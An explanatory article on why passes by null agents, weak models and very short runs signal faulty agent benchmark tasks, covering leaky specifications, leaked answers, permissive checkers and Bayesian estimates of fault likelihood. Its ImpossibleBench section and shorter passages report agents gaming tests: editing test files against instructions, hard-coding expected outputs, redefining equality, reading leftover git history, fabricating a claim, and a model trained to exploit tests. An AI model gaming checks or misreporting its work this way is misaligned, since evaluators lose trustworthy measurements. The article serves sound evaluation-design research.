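# Passes by weak agents and very short runs as signs of faulty agent benchmark tasks

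## How agent tasks are graded and how a pass can be unearned

An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks for measuring what AI agents can do. An agent is a language model that uses tools. It runs a command or clicks a button, reads the result and chooses its next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. When it stops, a program or a second model checks whether it passed, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks passed. Developers use these scores to choose between models, and they train new models on similar tasks, so it matters whether a pass shows that the agent did the task.

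Some passes clearly don't show that the agent can do the task. Agents that do nothing have passed tasks that their designers thought demanding, as have small models that fail almost everything else and runs that ended after a few commands. Such passes are a reason to suspect the task rather than the agent, and one has to know the parts of a task to see what could be wrong with it.

### The task package and one run through it

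*SkillsBench* (2026) calls a task and everything needed to run and grade it a "task package". It has four parts: an instruction, an environment (usually a container, a small isolated computer system that holds the task's files), a reference solution that proves the task can be solved, and a checker that decides whether a run passed. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the same four parts for Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line tasks. Many papers call the reference solution the "oracle" and the checker the "verifier" or "grader".

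In an invented example, a shop keeps its orders in orders.csv. A script, report.py, should add up the orders for each region, subtract the refunds, and write the totals to report.csv. The orders file shows refunds in brackets, as accountants write them, but the script can't read bracketed numbers, so it crashes at the first refund and never writes report.csv. The instruction reads, "Make report.py write the correct total for each region, net of refunds, to report.csv." The reference solution changes one line so that the script treats a bracketed number as negative. The checker runs report.py and compares each total in report.csv with a figure that the task's author worked out beforehand.

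A run of this task would roughly follow the procedure in *Meta-Task* (2026), which has agents write terminal tasks for training other agents. The benchmark software builds a fresh container and gives the agent the instruction and a terminal. The agent lists the files, runs the script, reads the error message, looks at a few rows of orders, edits the line, runs the script again and announces that it has finished. The software then mounts the folder of tests, and a short shell script runs them and writes a 1 or a 0 to a reward file. The agent never gets the reference solution. A log of its actions and observations is saved with the verdict but doesn't affect it.

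Careful builders test the package before any agent attempts the task. *FACET* (2026), another system for generating terminal tasks, runs the checker in a clean, untouched container and requires a score of 0, then runs the reference solution in a second clean container and requires a 1. These trials test the checker on only two of the many outcomes an agent could produce.

### What the checker looks at

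*Apodex Discovery* (2026) distinguishes outcome verification, which evaluates what the solver produced, from process verification, which evaluates how the solver produced it. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that most benchmark checkers verify outcomes, testing whether the expected files exist, tests pass or specified conditions hold. An agent's claims about its own work shouldn't count. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

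There are good reasons to grade only the outcome and ignore the steps an agent took. Anthropic found that checkers that require a fixed sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers hadn't anticipated. Bercovich (2026), drawing on experience with Terminal-Bench, writes in *Good Benchmarks* that a task can't require one text editor when another would do, and would allow constraints on process only to prevent cheating. In the shop example, an agent that fixes the one line and an agent that rewrites the whole script both deserve a pass. But Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that checking only the outcome can reward a superficially correct result that came from an invalid shortcut.

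Checkers also differ in which part of the outcome they inspect. For code, they usually use unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, a repair has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. A wrong program can pass unit tests if the inputs are poorly chosen. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the function relu, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Tests that use only negative numbers can't tell it from a program that always returns zero. The paper reports a similar problem in KernelBench, where models write code for graphics processors. The automatic tests varied the numbers in the input arrays but never the arrays' shapes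 or layout in memory, and the measured rate of correct programs was 31 percentage points too high.

When a task is to change something in a database or on a desktop, the checker can compare the final state with a target state. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of legacy desktop software, takes snapshots of a patient database before and after the run and accepts only the intended changes to rows or fields. Zhu and colleagues recommend also checking the parts of the state that should not change, and choosing a target complex enough that a random or trivial change is unlikely to produce it.

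Short-answer questions call for string matching. A checker that requires the whole reply to equal the stored answer tends to be too strict; Anthropic describes one that rejected "96.12" because the stored value had more decimals. If the checker only requires the reply to contain the answer, an agent can pass by listing every candidate. For open-ended work such as research reports, benchmarks often use a language model as judge. A model judge can handle free text, but its verdicts vary between gradings and need calibration against human graders. Luo and colleagues add that model judges tend to give unearned credit.

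One benchmark may combine several of these methods, and the choice of methods determines which mistakes go undetected. Suppose the agent in the shop example leaves report.py broken, adds up the orders itself and types the totals into report.csv. This run passes if the grader only compares report.csv with the correct totals, but it fails if a unit test runs the script on a different orders file.

### Two conditions for a pass to mean something

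Zhu and colleagues reduced these problems to two conditions, which organise their Agentic Benchmark Checklist of July 2025. They drew the checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks, from published reports of flaws and from their own work as benchmark builders. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the task targets. Outcome validity holds when a positive verdict really does indicate that the agent succeeded. Together they form a chain:

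target capability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive verdict

Of the ten popular benchmarks that they went on to assess, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

The links from capability to success and from success to a positive verdict should hold in both directions, and either direction can fail. If capable agents can't get a positive verdict, the task may be impossible or the checker too strict. Dong and colleagues looked for errors of this sort in 150 runs that five computer-use benchmarks had scored as failures, and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. Their sample contained no passes, so it gives no estimate of how many passes are wrong. In the other direction, a pass should mean that the agent succeeded, and success should mean that it has the capability. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement only in this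 direction, saying that a score supports a claim about capability as long as the capability remains necessary for success. This direction is also easier to apply to a single run, because a capable agent will sometimes fail by bad luck, but an agent without the capability shouldn't pass a sound task except by rare luck.

### Three faults that make a task leaky

A task is leaky if an agent can pass it without doing the intended work. The shop example can be leaky because of its specification, its files or its checker.

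A trivial specification is a stated goal that is already met, or that almost any action would meet. Suppose the task author forgets to put any refunds into orders.csv. The script then reads no numbers in brackets, so it doesn't crash and writes the correct totals on the first try. An agent that does nothing has reached the goal. The checker makes no mistake, because the totals are correct, but reaching the goal no longer requires the ability to repair a script, so the fault breaks task validity. *TerminalWorld* (2026) guards against this with a trial that runs nothing in the container and requires every test to fail.

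An answer is leaked when the agent can get at the solution or at information that gives it away. Suppose the task's author computed the correct totals with a repaired version of the script and left that version in a temporary folder inside the container. An agent that finds it can copy it over report.py. The report and the verdict are again correct, but the agent has shown only that it can find and copy a file. This too is a failure of task validity, and the checklist includes isolating agents from the answers under that heading. Real leaks can be less visible than a stray file. KernelBench left correct results in the memory of the graphics processor, where a submitted program could read them by reading past the end of its own data. Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage in some internal evaluations by examining the git history (the record of changes to the code) left by earlier trials. Trials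 with an empty run and a reference solution wouldn't reveal this kind of leak, since the untouched container still fails and the reference solution still passes.

A permissive checker accepts outcomes that are wrong or incomplete. If the checker in the shop example tests only that report.csv exists and has one line per region, an agent can stop the crash by telling the script to skip any row it can't read. The run passes because the file has all its lines, even though every refund is missing from the totals. The task is still valid, but the grading lacks outcome validity because it passes an agent that failed the task. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications, had this fault. One attack works by making a database pause, and the checker looked for the command SLEEP in the database log without checking that the command had run. An agent could therefore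 pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in a query, and Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 32.5%.

Some faults can be assigned to either condition. If the instruction for the orders file without refunds had asked for a script that handles refunds correctly in any orders file, the supplied script would not meet that goal, but the checker would still pass it because the file has no refund to try it on. The missing row would then count as a permissive checker and break outcome validity. The repair is to add a refund either way. Similarly, τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, passes an agent that returns nothing, and Zhu and colleagues list this pass under task validity in their overview and under outcome checks in their findings.

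### Unearned passes and deliberate cheating

Luo and colleagues, at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, call a pass legitimate if the solution reflects the capability the task was meant to test, and unearned if it doesn't. By that definition, the agent that did nothing, the one that copied the author's script and the one that skipped the refunds received unearned passes. These agents weren't necessarily looking for a way around the task. The one that skipped the refunds may well have believed it had fixed the bug.

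Only some unearned passes are deliberate cheating. Luo and colleagues label an unearned pass a violation only if the run contains evidence that the agent used a concrete mechanism, such as bypassing the evaluation or misrepresenting its work, that it chose the mechanism knowingly, and that the mechanism was relevant to the grade. One of their cases did not meet this standard. An agent on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, fetched a web page that returned only an introductory fragment, but it still reported that a work of art was number 17 on the page's list, and it passed. The agent had probably made the claim up, but nothing in the run showed that it was trying to exploit a weakness in the grading.

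Deciding whether a pass is legitimate or unearned also takes judgement. Another of their unearned passes went to an agent that wrote all seven requested tests, all working, but put them in a new file when the grading rubric required an existing one. "Unearned" seems harsh if the task is meant to measure the ability to write tests. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate or unearned and agreed on 34. However, the kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25 (0.74 after an adjustment for lopsided labels). One of the two was consistently stricter.

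An agent can pass a task without any strategy. Shao and colleagues describe an empty submission that received full credit on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long tasks. It received no credit once they validated the submitted files before scoring. They also stress that searching, caching and reading files can follow every rule and still spoil the measurement.

Institutions define "cheating" differently. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, Hamin and Edelman use the word whenever a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide cheating into "solution contamination", which is close to a leaked answer, and "grader gaming", which is close to a permissive checker. NIST explains that the validity of a measurement depends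 on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's own intent. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reserves the word for actions that are out of scope or explicitly disallowed and that serve as a shortcut to the goal. By that definition, an agent that takes no action can pass without cheating.

Audits of deliberate exploitation have to look for intent in the record of a run. Finding a task that allows unearned passes doesn't require evidence of intent, because a fault that lets one agent pass by accident will let others pass too. The direct method is to read the task's instruction, files and checker, but this is slow. Bercovich mentions tasks with hundreds of files, and wants every reviewer to be able to solve the task they review. Any benchmark that several agents have attempted already has a record of which agents passed each task and in how many steps.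 How much can we learn about a task from that record before anyone reads the checker's code?

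## Why an unexpected pass is evidence of a faulty task

One attack in CVE-Bench requires the agent to make a web application send a request to a forbidden outside server. The checker tested only whether that server had received a request. Agents passed so consistently in trial runs that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug. They found that the agents could reach the server directly from the same container network, without attacking the application. When they made the server refuse direct requests, the agents' success rates fell by 10%.

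Here a pattern of passes pointed to a fault before anyone had located it. In their checklist, the same researchers recommend inspecting outliers in pilot runs and suspecting a shortcut if agents succeed only on the difficult tasks. The reasoning behind this advice can only estimate how likely a fault is, although it resembles a proof.

### The argument and its weak points

As a deduction, the argument has three premises:

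1. An agent can pass a sound task only by using capability C.
2. This agent lacks C, or its run was too short to have used it.
3. This agent passed.

The pass therefore came from something other than C, so the task isn't sound. This argument is valid, and the record of the run shows whether the agent passed, but the other two premises are seldom strictly true.

Someone who claims that a task can only be passed with ability C will tend to define C too narrowly if they have the reference solution in mind. In the shop example, a small model that can't trace the crash might still write a new script from the instruction, and that pass would be as fair as one that used the one-line repair.

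*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common second routes are. The researchers restricted the containers for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 as a company's security department might, with a short list of permitted network addresses, read-only system folders and no administrator rights. The reference solution still passed on 50 tasks. For another 32, the researchers wrote a different solution that obeyed the restrictions and reached the official passing state. So more than a third of the tasks have at least two working solutions, although some pairs may differ only in detail. The share could be higher, because the researchers had no reason to look for a second solution to the 50 tasks where the reference still passed. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) notes that a passing reference route establishes one accepted solution. The audit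 rules in *TestJack* (2026), a system for auditing coding benchmarks, don't count a departure from the reference solution as a defect if the result meets the specification.

Defining C to cover every legitimate way of meeting the instruction fixes the first premise but makes the second harder to defend, because the agent must then lack all of those abilities, not just the one the task's author had in mind.

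The judgment that an agent lacks C is an estimate based on its results on other tasks, and those results depend on more than the model. Davidovich and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Without any security restrictions, it passed 71.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials in OpenAI's Codex and 34.5% in xAI's Grok Build. Anyone who knew only the lower figure would have found many of the Codex passes surprising, even though the tasks were the same. An average can also mislead within a single harness, because a model that passes 10% of a benchmark may pass a tenth of the tasks every time and the rest never. Item response models partly address this by estimating each model's chance of passing each task. The judgment that a run was too short to have used C is also an estimate. It relies on someone's idea of how many steps the work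 needs, and a single command can write a whole program.

An agent that lacks the capability can also pass by luck, and the chance of that depends mostly on how much the checker requires. A guess passes half the time if the checker requires a yes-or-no answer, but essentially never if it requires forty regional totals to the cent.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses "lucky pass" in a different sense, for passing runs with a poor working process, such as blind retries, edits that undo earlier progress, or no testing of the result. It compares each run with a merged map of other passing runs on the same task, and labels 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified as lucky, with rates from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. Some of these agents may have passed by chance, but a messy run can also end in a correct repair that the agent fully understood, so the 10.7%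 is not an estimate of how often agents pass by guessing.

### From proof to odds

What survives these objections is a comparison. An agent that shouldn't be able to do the work is more likely to pass a leaky task than a sound one, so a pass should raise our suspicion by some amount. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

posterior odds of a fault = prior odds × P(pass | leaky) / P(pass | sound)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. P(pass | leaky) is the chance that this agent passes a leaky task, and P(pass | sound) is the chance that it passes a sound one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. Second routes, underestimated ability and luck all raise P(pass | sound) and so weaken the evidence. The deductive argument is the special case in which P(pass | sound) is zero.

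Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 50 of them leaky, and a weak model passes 60% of the leaky tasks and 10% of the sound ones (all figures are invented). Flagging every task the model passes would flag 30 leaky tasks and 95 sound ones. A flagged task therefore has a 24% chance of being leaky, compared with 5% for a task picked at random. The probability rises because the model is six times as likely to pass a leaky task as a sound one, which is a likelihood ratio of 6.

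If a null agent passes 20% of the leaky tasks and 0.1% of the sound ones, it flags about 10 leaky tasks and 1 sound task. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 200, which raises the odds that a task is leaky from 1:19 to more than 10:1.

Run length can help separate leaky tasks from sound ones among those the weak model passes. If 70% of its passes on leaky tasks were short, compared with 10% of its passes on sound tasks, keeping only the short passes would leave 21 leaky tasks and 9 or 10 sound ones. In the table, precision is the share of flagged tasks that are leaky, and recall is the share of leaky tasks that are flagged.

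| Flag (invented figures) | Leaky tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model passes | 30 | 95 | 24% | 60% |
| Null agent passes | about 10 | about 1 | about 91% | 20% |
| Weak model passes in a short run | 21 | 9.5 | about 69% | 42% |

Even a precision of 24% can save a lot of work. A reviewer who reads the 125 tasks that the weak model passed will find 30 faults, compared with about six in 125 tasks picked at random.

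The null agent is wrong far less often, but it misses four leaky tasks in five, so its failures are only weak evidence that a task is sound. About 40 of the roughly 989 tasks it fails are leaky, which means that a task it fails still has a 4% chance of being leaky, down from 5%. A failure by the weak model lowers the chance more, to 2.3%, because the weak model passes most leaky tasks.

These results depend on the share of tasks assumed to be leaky, and published estimates vary. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents could pass without a correct repair on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% of those in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the same source. Luo and colleagues cite an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks that found 16% hackable from the task description alone. These estimates measure different things, since a deliberate attacker can find openings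 that a weak model would not find by chance. If 16% of the 1,000 tasks were leaky and nothing else changed, the weak model would flag 160 × 60% = 96 leaky tasks and 840 × 10% = 84 sound ones, and its precision would rise to 53%. If only 1% were leaky, its precision would fall to about 6%. A flag from the same model can therefore be good grounds for suspicion on a hastily built benchmark but nearly worthless on a carefully checked one.

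### Repeated attempts and related models

Benchmarks often run an agent several times on each task. Flagging every task that the weak agent passed at least once is a mistake, because it can flag most of the sound tasks too. Suppose the weak agent has a 0.1 chance of passing any given sound task on each attempt. Its chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so about 620 of the 950 sound tasks would be flagged. If its chance of passing a leaky task is 0.6 per attempt, it would almost certainly pass every leaky task at least once, but precision would drop from 24% to about 7%.

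Flagging tasks by pass rate works much better with the same ten attempts. Requiring at least four passes out of ten flags about 47 of the 50 leaky tasks and only 12 of the sound ones, for a precision of roughly 80%.

That improvement depends on every sound task giving the model the same small chance of passing. If the 10% instead means that the model reliably passes 95 easy tasks and never passes the other 855, ten attempts will flag the same 95 tasks as one attempt did. Repeating the attempts rules out luck, but it doesn't correct a wrong estimate of the model's ability. If a weak model passes a task ten times out of ten, the passes aren't flukes, but the task may be either leaky or merely easy.

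A result recorded as one pass in one trial may include many attempts to satisfy the checker. Davidovich and colleagues count any retries inside the harness as part of a single trial, and some benchmarks let an agent submit several times and see which tests failed.

A single pass is enough to show that a task can be exploited, however rarely agents do so, if someone has examined the attempt and confirmed the exploit. In their comparisons across models, Luo and colleagues count a task as violated if any one attempt contains a confirmed exploit. A weak model's pass that nobody has examined does not prove that the task can be exploited.

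Adding more weak models has a similar problem, because the same tasks tend to be easy for different models. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which models rebuild programs from scratch, reports that the order of tasks by pass rate is broadly consistent across models. Models from one developer, or with much the same training data, are likely to agree even more. If two weak models with the same pass rates were independent on sound tasks and on leaky ones, both would pass 60% × 60% = 36% of the leaky tasks and 10% × 10% = 1% of the sound ones. The pair would then flag 18 leaky tasks and 9 or 10 sound ones, a precision of about 65%. But suppose the second model passes 80% of the leaky tasks that the first one passed, and 70% of the sound ones. The pair then flags 24 leaky tasks and about 66 sound ones, and the precision is 27%, hardly better than with one model.

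So five related models passing the same task may be little more evidence of a fault than one model passing it. The task may have a flaw that lets them all pass, or it may just be easy for models of that kind. A signal whose errors have different causes helps more. Run length is useful in the example above because short passes are much rarer among the false alarms than among the true flags.

### ImpossibleBench, where no pass can be earned

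*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes a legitimate pass impossible, so nobody has to estimate the chance of one. It takes coding tasks and changes the unit tests so that they contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification fails the tests, so any agent that passes must have violated the specification, whether the agent is strong or weak and however long it worked.

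Claude Sonnet 4 changed the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change alters the expected result of a single test, so a function that should return 4 for the input 2 must now return 5. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds the altered copy, so the function must return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The benchmark has 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with a one-off and a conflicting version.

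The researchers then checked that the tasks were impossible. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the changed tests against the original correct repair and against an empty repair, which is equivalent to a null agent. Both should fail. One or the other passed on 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, and the researchers removed those tasks. They skipped this check for the LiveCodeBench problems because they had no standard solutions for them, so it is a little less certain that those tasks are impossible.

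The agents could read and edit the test files, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on failed tests. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. More capable models generally passed more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed less often than the older Sonnet 3.7.

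In the passing runs, agents used four methods. Some edited the tests. Some wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected value. Others redefined equality so that every comparison came out true. The rest wrote code that counted how often the test had called the function and gave a different answer the second time.

Every pass on the benchmark is known to be unearned, so it also shows how hard it is to recognise an unearned pass from the record of a run. Zhong and colleagues gave the records to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 and asked them to identify cheating. The two models caught 86–89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 had justified its wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility", and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

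The benchmark's faults were planted to measure how readily models exploit tests, but they also let us observe P(pass | leaky) directly. This probability varies widely for the same tasks. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems when given a loose instruction to implement the specification and pass all tests, but only 1% when given the strict instruction. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on the SWE-bench tasks close to zero, though it also hurt performance on the original tasks. When agents could hand the task to a human instead, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Models also passed the impossible version more often when the original task was easier, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code.

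More recent models differ just as widely. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench half with three submissions per run. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All of these passes were on one-off tasks rather than conflicting tasks, where special treatment of one input isn't enough. Someone using only Haiku's passes would have flagged two of the 120 tasks, although all 120 were faulty.

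Training can also change how often a model passes impossible tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in coding environments that rewarded exploiting the tests. Its pass rate on the LiveCodeBench half rose from 3% to 38%. The tasks were equally impossible before and after training, so a check that flagged every task the model passed would have caught more than ten times as many faulty tasks afterward, with no change in the benchmark. A weak model's failures are therefore poor evidence that a task is sound unless one also knows how readily that model takes shortcuts.

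## Passes by agents that do nothing, act at random or give a fixed answer

A null agent follows a fixed policy, such as stopping at once, pressing random keys or giving every task the same reply. It is usually a few lines of code and costs almost nothing to run. Because it has none of the ability that a task needs, it can pass a sound task only by luck. A weak model's pass is harder to interpret because the model may have some of that ability.

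There are four common kinds, which are useful for finding different weaknesses:

| Null agent | What it does | What its pass can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty run | Stops without acting or replying | A goal that is already met, or a checker that accepts a missing answer |
| Random agent | Takes a random valid action at every step | A task with few possible outcomes, or a pass mark that chance can reach |
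| Constant output | Gives the same answer every time | One answer that is right in most cases, or a checker that looks only at format |
| Data dump | Replies with all the data it can read | A checker that searches the reply for the answer and ignores the rest |

Null agents rarely find leaked answers, because an agent usually has to look for them. A data dump might happen to include one if the task's author expected the agent to calculate a figure that was already stored in the environment.

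### The unchanged database in τ-bench

In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. It talks to a simulated customer, has to follow the company's written policy, and can change bookings or orders in a database. At the end, the checker compares the database with a target and, for some tasks, also requires the agent's replies to contain specific text.

Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids. Zhu and colleagues describe a task in which the customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. The correct final database is therefore identical to the starting one, and this task has no required text, so an agent that stops immediately passes.

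An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 35% on the airline tasks. The do-nothing agent compares even better on pass^k, a measure of reliability that credits a task only if the agent passes it in all of k attempts. An ordinary agent's pass^k tends to fall as k rises because it sometimes makes mistakes. The do-nothing agent gets the same result every time, so its airline score stays at 38% for any k.

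Zhu and colleagues also considered an agent that replies with the entire database. It changes nothing, so it passes the same tasks as the empty run. It also passes tasks where the required text is an entry copied word for word from the database. These make up another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, bringing its totals to 40% and 9.6%.

τ-bench's official scorer works well when it has something to compare. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through it in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. An unaltered passing run scored 1, while a copy with one wrong database entry and a run with a wrong answer in the reply both scored 0. On a refusal task, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged and often requires no particular answer, so the scorer has little to compare.

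WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, has a similar weakness in its "N/A" tasks, where the agent should report that the request has no answer. A language model judges these replies, and Zhu and colleagues found that it accepted an empty one. They estimate that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4–5.2%, but that range also covers faults in its string matching and other errors by the judge.

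### When doing nothing is the right answer

A benchmark designer could object that the passes on τ-bench are correct, because the airline doesn't owe the customer a refund and the database ends in the correct state if the agent leaves the booking alone. Refusal tasks are also useful because without them, an agent that grants every request would never lose a point for breaking the rules.

The scores support part of this objection. If the GPT-4o agent had passed every airline task that doing nothing passes, it would have scored at least 38%. It scored 35%, so it must have failed some of them, presumably by making a change it shouldn't have. A failure on a refusal task is therefore informative, but a pass is much less so, because an agent that never read the request gets the same mark as one that applied the policy correctly.

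Whether these passes are false alarms depends on what the task is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure restraint, doing nothing is correct and the task is sound. But τ-bench is supposed to measure whether agents can deal with customers and follow a company's rules, and an agent that does nothing has done neither. Even judged by outcome alone, doing nothing differs from refusing a refund, because the customer should learn that there will be no refund. The database doesn't show whether anyone told them.

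One repair is to require positive evidence of the decision in the agent's reply. τ-bench tasks can already require the reply to contain certain text. If that text is "non-refundable", an agent that does nothing fails, but one that tells every customer "Sorry, your ticket is non-refundable" passes. Requiring a detail that only the booking contains, such as the fare class, would make that agent fail too. An agent that dumps data into its reply would still pass unless the checker also penalised irrelevant text.

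A checker could instead require a record that the agent opened the booking. This would test how the agent did the task, but it seems unlikely to penalise a valid approach, because it's hard to see how an agent could apply the fare rules without reading the fare.

Designers can also pair each refusal task with one that needs action. The second task might differ only in that the ticket is refundable, and the agent would get credit only for passing both. An agent that does nothing, always refuses or always pays then fails every pair. An agent that chooses between refusing and paying at random, with equal probability, passes a quarter of the pairs on average.

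*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison in a benchmark where agents take psychology experiments in a web browser. In one experiment, the agent studies 50 pictures, then sees 100, half of them new, and must say which it has seen before. An agent that always answers "old" is right about every old picture. The scoring therefore compares how often an agent answers "old" for old pictures and for new ones. Both rates are 100% for this agent, so it gets no credit for telling old pictures from new ones.

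Pairing requires writing more tasks, and it doesn't help people interpret scores from an existing benchmark. The easiest option is to publish the null agent's score as a floor next to the other scores. Zhu and colleagues include this in their checklist and note that neither OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, nor KernelBench reported this score.

A floor is a useful warning, but it doesn't show what an agent can do. The GPT-4o agent passed 35% of the airline tasks, and those could all be tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing, or they could all be among the other 62%. Its pass rate on that 62% could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 56% (35/62). Reporting the two groups separately would give the actual rate.

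### Random agents in CogArena

CogArena's floor comes from a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. Fernandez and colleagues ran it ten times on each of the ten experiments and scored the 100 sessions with the same code they used for the models. A session earns marks for finishing the experiment, for accuracy compared with human participants, and for showing "signatures", patterns that people reliably produce. For example, people judge the direction of a cloud of moving dots more accurately when more of the dots move together.

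The first round of random runs exposed faults in the signatures. In one experiment, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate. One signature required only that the agent sometimes cooperate, which random key presses easily achieved. The replacement requires the agent to cooperate more than half the time after the other player has cooperated.

Another experiment used a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. One signature was meant to detect a preference for elements that open up many further combinations. The researchers dropped it because random play happened to pick the useful starting elements often and so showed the same preference. They tightened two other signatures in the same game to require results above what random play can reach.

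After these changes, the random agent passed each remaining signature in less than half of its sessions. On scales from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.159 for accuracy and 0.184 for signatures. The signature score is above zero partly because random behaviour will often point in the right direction, and the marking rule gives half a mark to a pattern that does so without being statistically significant.

The random agent's composite score was 31.31 out of 100, and about 17 of those points were credit for finishing. It completed every session, which none of the four models in the main study did, so it would have ranked first on completion alone. The models averaged between 45.7 and 58.7 over sessions with enough data to measure the signatures. Over all sessions, the weakest model averaged 26.4, below the random agent, because it finished few of the experiments it started.

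A model can also score below the floor on a sound task because of its own behavior. In CogArena's foraging experiment, the player collects rewards from a patch and has to decide when to leave for another. All four models scored below the random agent because they stayed at their current patch in 96% of their decisions.

### Fixed answers and well-formed nonsense

A fixed answer can do well if one value is correct most of the time. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a checker designed to prevent this. One of the paper's programming tasks asks for software that works out the layout of web pages. The value "display: block" is correct for most elements, so a program that always prints it would often be right about that property. The checker gives credit for an element only if all of its layout values are correct, so this program fails.

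Another of their tasks is to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua. Some of the test programs must stop with an error. Without those programs, an interpreter that ignored failed checks in a program could pass by running everything to the end. As with the paired refusal tasks, no single behaviour is right for all the tests.

Other checkers can give credit for the form of a submission even when its content is missing or false. Zhang and colleagues audited their own ComtradeBench, in which agents download trade records from an unreliable data service and clean them. An empty data file with well-formed metadata and a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file. The scorer checked the number of records against the number the agent reported, but did not compare the records themselves with the true ones.

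A rule-based script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100 on this benchmark, while two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, scored 97.5 each. Part of the problem was the standard harness, which is outside the task package. It retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the file, which left the model almost nothing to decide. Seven models tested under this harness all submitted identical files, so even a scorer that used the true records gave them equal marks. With that scorer, and with those decisions left to the model, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974.

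A follow-up experiment also used fixed scripts, to check whether models retrieved fewer records because they coped badly with pressure. Each model had a limited number of requests, and in one condition the limit tightened partway through the run. The tightening reduced the share of records that the three models retrieved by 0.046 to 0.087. A script that simply retried every failed request lost 0.096, more than any model, so the tighter limit was enough to explain the loss without any bad decisions by the models.

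### Tests that must fail first

In software tasks, the usual way to simulate an agent that does nothing is to run the tests on the unrepaired program. The tests must fail before the reference change and pass after it, a control that resembles FACET's pair of trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this control for tasks that the company built from real code changes and used to train Beam, an open-weight model.

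A test that fails before the correct repair and passes after it is "fail-to-pass", and one that passes both before and after is "pass-to-pass". An agent that does nothing passes every pass-to-pass test, so it can score well if a benchmark gives partial credit. For example, if a task has one fail-to-pass test and nineteen pass-to-pass tests, and the score is the share of tests passed, an empty repair gets 95%. Requiring every test to pass removes the problem.

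Reflection also created tasks from working projects. An agent removed a feature and its tests, and the new task was to rebuild the feature. With the feature removed, the remaining tests had to pass and the task's own checker had to fail. The checker then had to pass once the original code was restored.

For command-line tasks, Reflection ran the empty script and the reference solution five times each and required the right score every time. Even a script that does nothing is worth repeating, because the environment or the checker may behave differently from one run to the next. If a checker passes an empty script one time in ten, five runs have about a 41% chance of exposing the fault, compared with 10% for a single run.

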